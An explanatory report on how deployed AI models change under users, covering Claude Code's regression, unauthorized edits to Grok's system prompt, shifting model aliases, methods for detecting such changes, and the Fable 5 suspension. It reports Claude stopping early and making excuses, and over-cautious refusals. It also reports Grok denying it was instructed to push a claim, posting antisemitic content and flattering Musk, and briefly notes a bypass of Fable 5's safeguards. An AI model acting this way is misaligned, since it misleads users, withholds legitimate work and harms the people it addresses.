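In early April 2026, while Anthropic was still investigating, a long analysis of Claude Code's behaviour appeared on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the analysis to Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD. The analysis covered 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, using records that Claude Code stores on the user's computer. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026), contains the same figures and gives the details.

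Until 12 February, Claude read 6.6 files per edit. From 8 to 23 March, it read 2.0. The share of edits to files Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The user interrupted Claude 5.9 times per 1,000 tool uses in March, up from 0.9 before. These figures come from records of the sessions, so they are better evidence than a general impression that Claude had become careless.

But the data seem to come from one engineer, who had Claude write the report. Most of his January logs were missing. In March he also went from running at most three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects, and different work may need a different amount of reading. In the report, a script that detected Claude stopping early or making excuses went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the engineer wrote the script in response to such behaviour, so it may not have been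 running earlier.

The dates are a bigger obstacle to confirming Anthropic's explanation with the logs. Files read per edit had already fallen from 6.3 to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The logs end six days after the caching bug began and two weeks before the length limit. InfoQ does find that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, though it adds that the postmortem does not verify every claim.

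Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, argued in a reply on Hacker News, posted as bcherny, that Claude had misread its own logs. Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from the display and the stored records in March, and he said this did not affect how much the model reasoned. His objection weakens the report's estimates of reasoning length for March, which rely on an indirect measure. It does not explain why Claude read fewer files, or why the estimated length had already fallen by 67% in late February.

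Cherny also mentioned a change that fits the dates better. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. In another exchange, Cherny examined five conversations in which a user had set the effort to high. Claude had not reasoned at all at the turns where it made things up. He said his team was investigating. The personal blog post *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) adds that Laurenzo's team had already been using maximum effort. If so, the lower default cannot explain their trouble. Anthropic's postmortem does not list adaptive thinking as a cause. It may have contributed, but Laurenzo's logs cannot separate its effect from that of the new model, which arrived at the same time.

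Other outside measurements are less informative. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but the article does not describe the method. It also cites the testing company Veracode, which found security flaws in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7 and in 51% with the older Opus 4.1. Both results are poor, but a difference of one percentage point is hardly evidence of a decline.

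### The dispute over cost and candour

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had made Claude worse to compensate. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes outages and stricter limits at busy times, which made the theory plausible. Anthropic admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied that it degrades its models to cope.

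The postmortem does not fully remove the suspicion. Two of the three changes reduced the text the system had to process, and Anthropic made the first knowing that results would be slightly worse. Its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true only if "model" excludes the product's default settings. But both changes also made Claude Code faster and users' allowances last longer, and Anthropic had announced the lower default within the program, so neither change is good evidence of a secret attempt to save money.

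Anthropic was slower to explain the problems than to fix them. Nolan reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of a software consultancy, pointed out to LeadDev that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first of the three changes. Anthropic responded to criticism that it had not been open enough by saying it had fully documented the causes. It also reset all subscribers' usage limits.

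After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on the servers that customers use. These may have helped it immediately rule out a fault in the API and the servers in 2026, but they did not catch problems in Claude Code. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the public version and to test every change to the system prompt on a broad set of evaluations. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual rollout for changes that might make Claude less capable.

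Complaints continued later in 2026, when several users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian news report based on TechCrunch, quotes Edwin Arbus of Anthropic, who denied any sabotage and attributed some of the behaviour to excessive caution. Some of the users had asked Claude what went wrong, but Drew Breunig, a software founder, objected that its answers prove nothing because Claude almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was right.

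## Grok's altered instructions in 2025

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that its employees had twice changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission. It blamed a third incident on a faulty update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that all three incidents affected users of X, Musk's social network. None required new weights. Anyone who could edit Grok's instructions could change what it told everybody, with or without xAI's approval.

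### The three incidents

In February, users found a new line in Grok's instructions for searching the web: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because xAI let users view the system prompt, according to Fortune (2025). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company, thinking it would help. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported his confirmation on 23 February and added that xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. It is unclear exactly how long the line was in place, though Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the block as brief.

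The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. According to xAI's statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. CNBC reporters got the same kind of answer when they tested Grok.

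xAI called the edit unauthorised and reversed it, but did not name the person responsible or say what had happened to them. Outsiders therefore have only the company's word that nobody in charge had approved it. Grok's own answers did not help. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, Grok denied it. In February, by contrast, it had correctly told users about the line on Musk and Trump, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. The same article reports that Grok later expressed doubt that the Holocaust had killed six million Jews, and that xAI attributed this answer to the May edit too.

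The worst incident was on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some of them to people who had not asked for such content. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored a set of discarded instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at about 3 p.m. the next day. The company had noticed the bad answers that morning, at least three hours earlier. People could still talk to Grok in private chats after the shutdown, according to the local broadcaster KEYT.

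xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, removing parts of the system and checking whether the fault went away. They identified three lines in Grok's instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Grok reads the thread above its reply, so in a thread full of hate speech, matching the tone meant producing more of it. xAI said that in such cases the instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values.

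This account may be incomplete. Czopek reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) that xAI had also told Grok, over the weekend before the incident, not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI did not include this instruction in its list of three harmful lines, but it also removed the instruction on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The timing fits xAI's explanation slightly better, because the antisemitic replies caused an outcry within a day of the code update. But the two changes came so close together that outsiders cannot separate their effects. If the weekend instruction contributed, a deliberate decision by xAI was part of the cause.

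### Why a prompt is so easy to change

A system prompt is much quicker to rewrite or restore than a model's weights, and a single person can do it. Between 6 and 15 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's instructions at least five times, counting the faulty code update and the removals that followed.

Musk wanted some of these changes. WBUR (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation and got the answer "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which matches Musk's view.

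The New York Times tested the effect of the edits on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok the same questions under xAI's past system prompts, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. These results are good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant, but controlled it imprecisely.

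On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes the post, in which he hoped the next model would be better. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts, and that the changes to Grok's instructions seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content from its training.

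Grok's replies on X are public posts, so they stay up until someone deletes them, even after xAI restores an old prompt. xAI had to clean up pro-Hitler posts after July. In November 2025 it was again deleting posts, in which Grok had called Musk fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", or manipulation by users, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

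### The reviews xAI promised

The usual protection against a bad edit is to require a second person to approve it before it goes live. In February, by Babuschkin's account, the employee had not asked anyone. By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

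Less than two months later, the July update went live. A stricter review of prompt edits might not have stopped it, because a code change brought back the old lines. A staged rollout probably would have reduced the harm. Many of the bad replies were extreme and public, so a trial on a small share of posts should have exposed the problem within hours. After July, xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system to prevent further abuse.

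### What the published prompts made visible

Publishing the prompts helped outsiders at first. Journalists could quote the "politically incorrect" line before xAI had explained anything, and the Times needed the old prompts for its tests. On 15 July 2025 xAI announced another correction. When users asked Grok for its surname, it had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. It had also looked up what Musk or xAI thought when users asked for its opinion. Willison could link to the exact change, which included a new line telling Grok to base its responses on its own analysis.

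But the published prompts did not contain all the instructions Grok was following. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison points out that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July incident, never appeared in xAI's published prompt history, so anyone checking the public files on 8 July would not have found it. xAI was updating the files by hand, and Willison recommended a system that publishes each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

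xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. In November 2025 only two of the eight companies covered by Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) published the system prompts of their leading models. The other was Anthropic, which has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024 and keeps a log of changes, though the published versions leave out the descriptions of the model's tools.

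In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still listed 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to Grok's prompts. Given the pace of changes in July 2025, it seems more likely that the company stopped publishing its changes than that it made none for ten months.

Grok had at least three public failures in those months. In January 2026 people used it to make sexualised images of real women. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* found that the published safety rules, then two months old, prohibited sexual material involving children but also told Grok to assume good intent when users asked for images of young women. Outsiders could criticise that wording, but they could not see the repair in the same way because xAI said only that it had taken "technological measures", which applied to all users on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making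 Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

Researchers had to judge the result from the images themselves. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that around half of 20,000 sampled images from late December showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. But people could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app than on X. xAI controlled all of these services and could have restricted them together.

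The other two failures are less well documented. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026), a machine-written summary, reports that in March X investigated racist posts Grok had written in response to users' prompts. A similar summary, OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), reports that Grok gave nonsensical answers in August, mainly on a web version called Grok Lite, and that xAI blamed a temporary bug. Neither summary mentions an altered prompt, and the public files could not have revealed one if it was involved.

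### Guarding one channel or many

By xAI's account, the people who changed Grok's prompt worked for the company. Outsiders also have reason to want such access, as a 2020 attack on ordinary software showed. Attackers hid malicious code in genuine updates to Orion, network-management software from the American company SolarWinds. Customers installed the updates because they trusted the supplier. In December 2020 SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The update had therefore reached far more organisations than the attackers chose to break into.

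Defenders of central control can answer that one channel is easier to guard than many. A provider can hire specialists, review changes strictly and keep a complete log, while a small organisation that runs its own copy of a model may have none of these safeguards. But central control lowers the average number of people harmed only if the provider's safeguards are in fact better. Suppose a million people use one service, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone makes a harmful change to it. On average, 10,000 people a year are affected. If the same people were spread evenly over 100 separate services, each with the same 1% risk, the average would still be 10,000. The chance of at least one harmful change in a given year would rise from 1% to 63%, but each change would affect 10,000 people instead of a million.

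Central control therefore lowers the average harm only if the provider guards its channel better than separate operators would guard theirs, and by enough to offset the extra attackers that a bigger target attracts. xAI did not meet this standard in the first half of 2025, when a second employee evaded its controls less than three months after the first. Central control did let xAI undo each change for everyone afterwards. The size of the audience also helped, because users noticed and publicised the problem in February and May.

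An internal review also does nothing to restrain the people who run the company. Musk's overnight "fix" could have passed any review by people who answered to him. To catch such changes, outsiders need a record of what the provider is really serving. Chauvin and colleagues have developed a cheap way for outsiders to detect that a model behind an API has changed, but outsiders cannot use it to learn who made the change or whether anyone approved it.

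## Model names that stay the same while the model changes

The Chinese company DeepSeek let API customers request its general-purpose model under the name `deepseek-chat`. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten upgrades to the model behind that name between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025. A program that sent the same request throughout that period started out using a version of DeepSeek-V2 and ended up using DeepSeek-V3.2.

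Many customers probably benefited from this. DeepSeek reported better test scores with most of the upgrades, and the 22 September 2025 upgrade addressed complaints that the model mixed Chinese with English and sometimes produced odd characters. But DeepSeek replaced that version, V3.1-Terminus, a week later. According to DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*, customers could still reach it for comparison at a temporary web address that included its expiry date, 15 October. That gave them about two weeks to check whether the new version suited their product.

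A version number in the name does not guarantee a fixed model either. In April 2026, `deepseek-v4-flash` referred to a preview model. DeepSeek replaced it with a retrained version on 31 July, and on 10 September began routing the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. After that change, another company, CloudBase, was still offering the April preview under the same name and planned to withdraw it on 27 September, according to its *Notice on the Offline of DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview Model*.

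DeepSeek announced these changes, so they were not what Abraham and Bucknall call silent updates, which are changes in behaviour that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date. Customers who never read the changelog may find it hard to tell announced updates from silent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, which OpenAI could point at newer versions. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

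### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers and seven hosts that serve other companies' models on what they tell the public about changes. The providers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. All nine providers put version numbers or dates in their API names, but only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

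Seven of the nine publish numerical results from safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one the provider tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking" but does not say whether they apply to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot offered through the API. Anthropic comes closest, because its card for Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot. But some of the card's results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, and customers cannot verify which model the company's servers run.

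A stronger link between a model's name and the model itself is technically possible. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code that is computed from the deployed files and changes if they change. A researcher who records the hash during a test can later request that exact version. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the other hosts or at any of the nine providers.

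These scores come from a single rater. They also measure only public information, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models carelessly.

Abraham and Bucknall want providers to log every change to a system prompt, classifier or routing rule within a fixed period, and to repeat safety tests when a model's abilities or refusals shift by more than a set amount. They acknowledge that providers could learn to do well on the chosen tests while the model changes in other ways. Independent testing would help, but six of the nine providers have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

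### A one-token test for changes

Outsiders can detect some changes without a provider's help. Some APIs report the logarithms of the probabilities that a model calculates for its next token. Log probability tracking, a method developed by Chauvin and colleagues, sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

These numbers vary a little even when the model stays the same, because servers process each request together with others and may use different chips. One odd reading therefore proves nothing. The method collects *N* replies from each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token within each period. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the two averages for token *i*, and there are *n* tokens, the test statistic is

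S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose there are only two tokens, with averages of −0.50 and −1.20 in the first period and −0.70 and −1.00 in the second. Each average has moved by 0.20, so S is 0.20. A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a difference that large. It pools all 2*N* replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two equal groups and recalculates S. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.20 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model or the system that runs it has probably changed.

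Chauvin and colleagues tested log probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small models. It could often detect a single step of extra training on one example. They compared it with the more obvious approach of asking a model 100 algebra questions and seeing whether its accuracy changes. Given one altered and one unaltered model, log probability tracking would give the altered one the higher change score about 92% of the time, and the algebra test about 88%. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be about equally accurate. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, however, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking and $332 with the algebra questions.

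The low cost allowed the researchers to test 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, every hour for more than four months. They replaced the permutation test with a stricter rule, which compared 24 hourly replies with the next 24 and flagged only very large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes but had no independent record of what had really changed. When they asked providers about some early cases, xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

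Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Their published weights are fixed, but a host can compress them to save money, change the software around them, or serve another model instead. Customers who rent an open-weight model from a host therefore give up the stability of running their own copy.

Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, so rates are a better guide than the count of 34 to whether those models change more often. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had three suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined monitoring, or about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven companies, which mainly serve open-weight models, had 34 in 31.5 years, or about 1.1. The gap is large, but three changes are too few to measure it precisely.

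Log probability tracking cannot show whether answers got better or worse, or whether the cause was new weights, new software or different chips. It can also miss faults that affect few requests. When Anthropic's router began sending 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, an hourly check would have encountered the fault about once every five days. A provider could also recognise the letter "x" and treat it specially. The test is therefore most useful as an alarm for customers, who can then run more expensive tests of their own.

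Another limitation is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It looks for prompts after which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely to come next. At temperature zero, the model sometimes answers such a prompt with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so the same token appears every time.

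The researchers watched 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, a model host, confirmed one of them in its changelog. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different and larger model.

### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Users have worried about changing models since at least 2023, when many believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions. In the first edition of the study, they asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

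All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) also tested composite numbers. They concluded in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They found a change in behaviour but no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any ability.

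Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, so the March version had been doing more than guessing, at least with their prompt. But their data also support the distinction between behaviour and ability. When asked to think step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". Without that request, the March version scored only 59.6%. Most of its lead came from writing out its reasoning, and a different prompt might have got the June version to do the same. The older GPT-3.5 improved on the task over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

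The results for computer code were similar. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code alone. With the marks removed, the share of working answers rose from 50% to 70% between the two versions, according to a comment under the post on the blog now called AI as Normal Technology. The June version wrote better code, but it broke any program that ran its answers unedited.

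*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites the fall to 10% as drift without a version change. This is a mistake, because Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots that customers could request separately. Their study shows how much two versions of a model can differ, which matters to anyone whose alias moves from one to the other. Willison doubted at the time that GPT-4 had got worse, and in a July 2023 post was more concerned about how developers could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

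### How a better model can break a working product

OpenAI conceded in July 2023 that most of its measures of GPT-4 had improved but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", in a passage quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project. Average accuracy can rise despite such losses. For example, an update could raise a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from 90% to 92% while making 4% of its previously correct answers (36 of 900) wrong.

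| Invented example | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 56 | 44 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The provider sees 20 more right answers, but 36 of the 80 remaining errors are new. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. They can be especially harmful to existing customers, because people build products around what a model already does well. A company that uses the model only for tasks among the 900 the old model got right gets none of the 56 improvements, and its success rate falls from 100% to 96%. If its product needs five correct answers in a row, and the errors are independent, about 18% of runs will now fail.

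Some answers change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that when Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. A customer who finds that 4% of answers have gone wrong after an update should therefore also run the old version twice, to see how many answers change without one.

Developers can try to prevent negative flips during training. Positive-congruent training, first developed for image classifiers, trains the new model to answer correctly but also penalizes it for departing from the old model, especially on examples the old model got right. A stronger penalty preserves more of the old answers but can make it harder for the new model to improve. The penalty also protects only the kinds of task that appear in the training examples, and a provider does not have every customer's prompts.

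MUSCLE, a strategy that Echterhoff and colleagues published in 2024, has the same aim for language models. Chishti and colleagues cite the MUSCLE paper's finding that updates can cause negative flips even when average performance improves. Customers of a hosted model cannot retrain it this way, so they must either depend on the provider to do it or find the flips before they switch.

### Testing before switching, and the price of waiting

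A customer who pins a snapshot can test the next version before switching to it. Chishti and colleagues propose that customers first write down what their product requires. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database functions must pass their tests, all structured data must be correctly formatted, and no code may break the security rules. The customer then tests each requirement separately, so that better database code cannot make up for badly formatted data. If the new version fails any requirement, the software blocks the switch until someone reviews it.

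The researchers tried parts of this by hand, with 25 prompts and seven Claude models. Database and login functions stayed mostly stable across models, but structured data caused more trouble. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested information, and Sonnet 4 wrote one answer in JavaScript instead of Python.

In the same trial, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The researchers suspected a silent change to the infrastructure, since they were using Claude's web interface, where they could not pin a version. But other prompts also passed in one run and failed in another, so a single failure is weak evidence of an update.

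Reliable tests need many runs. Suppose a new version breaks the required format in 1% of its answers. If a customer runs 25 prompts five times each, there is still a 28% chance (0.99¹²⁵) that all 125 answers will be correctly formatted and the customer will miss the fault. It takes about 300 answers to reduce that chance to 5%, and the customer has to repeat the work for every requirement and every new version.

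To block an update, a customer also needs the old version to remain available. When a provider points an alias to a new model, that model is already in the customer's product by the time tests show a problem. The customer can then rewrite the prompts or switch to another model, but only the provider can restore the old model under that alias.

Pinned customers may also miss a safety repair, such as new training to refuse a dangerous kind of request. The provider can partly protect them by adding a classifier around the old weights, but then the pinned system no longer behaves exactly as it did when they tested it. Customers may not know they are missing a repair. Of nine providers, Abraham and Bucknall found only two that mark safety-related changes in their release notes. The risk of missing a repair is inferred from how pinning works, not from a documented incident, and it is unclear how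 often it has harmed customers.

A pinned snapshot doesn't last forever either, and its retirement date can depend on where the customer rents it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept it for another 11 months. Providers sometimes change their minds, as DeepSeek did in September 2026 when it kept V4 Pro in its API after customers asked for it.

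Once a provider retires a snapshot, its customers have to switch models whether or not the successor passes their tests. Those who have skipped several versions may have to deal with all the accumulated differences at once, by a deadline. Testing each new version when it is released spreads out that work and shows earlier which parts of a product will need changing.

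## The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and switched it off for everyone on 12 June, after the US government forbade foreign nationals to use it without a licence. The government was worried that people could get the model to help with cyberattacks. Unlike GPT-4o and Claude Code, Fable 5 had not been made worse by an update. Customers had only a few hours to prepare for the suspension. Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new safety classifier.

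Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests.

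### From release to shutdown

Shortly after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

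At 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a government licence before any foreign national could use the models, but did not order Anthropic to withdraw them. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner in the country access to controlled technology counts as a "deemed export".

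Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The programmer Simon Willison had a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the directive (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

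The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees and Anthropic's, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who used the model, because it could vet organisations but not the general public.

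On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he had withdrawn the remaining controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services. Customers who rent it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back soon after, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

### What customers lost

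Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's other models kept working, and Willison received an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older model. But the API did not automatically redirect his request. A program that specified Fable 5 and had no fallback would have failed until someone changed the model name.

Changing the model name might not be enough for a business. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check first whether Opus 4.8 met their customer commitments, data restrictions and validation procedures. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the firm also warned that a company could be using Fable 5 without knowing it, through a sales platform or coding tool that automatically adopts the latest model.

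The public record shows few concrete losses and has no reliable information on how many customers moved to Opus 4.8 or to a competitor. Customers had used Fable 5 for less than four days, which gave them little time to become dependent on it. GPT-4o had been in use far longer, and some of its users resisted its withdrawal. One Fable 5 customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the government over the directive. Mythos 5's partners may have lost more, because they were using it to find weaknesses before attackers did. Partners on the approved list went without it for two weeks, and others waited longer.

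### Repair by classifier

Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's original classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. For example, a request to find weaknesses in a program may come from an attacker or from the person who has to fix them. A wide margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but causes more refusals.

According to Anthropic, Amazon's method got only into this margin, where Fable 5 did routine defensive work. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported behaviour. It says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

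That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists unreported methods. Repeated attempts also raise the odds of success. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 69 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking single requests is therefore not enough, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse. It keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards.

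Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI is a testing body within the US Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. If Anthropic's report is accurate, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, but even a small one can affect many people. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests are dangerous. The old classifier blocks 90 of them and 1% of the harmless requests, while the new one blocks 99 and 2%. The new classifier therefore blocks nine more dangerous requests and about 10,000 more harmless ones.

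Anthropic reduced the harm from these mistakes by having Opus 4.8 answer blocked requests and notifying the user. This works well if the older model can do the task, but the user does not get the model they chose. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that it had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

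Companies that had tested Fable 5 on coding tasks in June needed to test it again in July, though Anthropic had announced the change and warned of its side effects.

### Whether the withdrawal was justified

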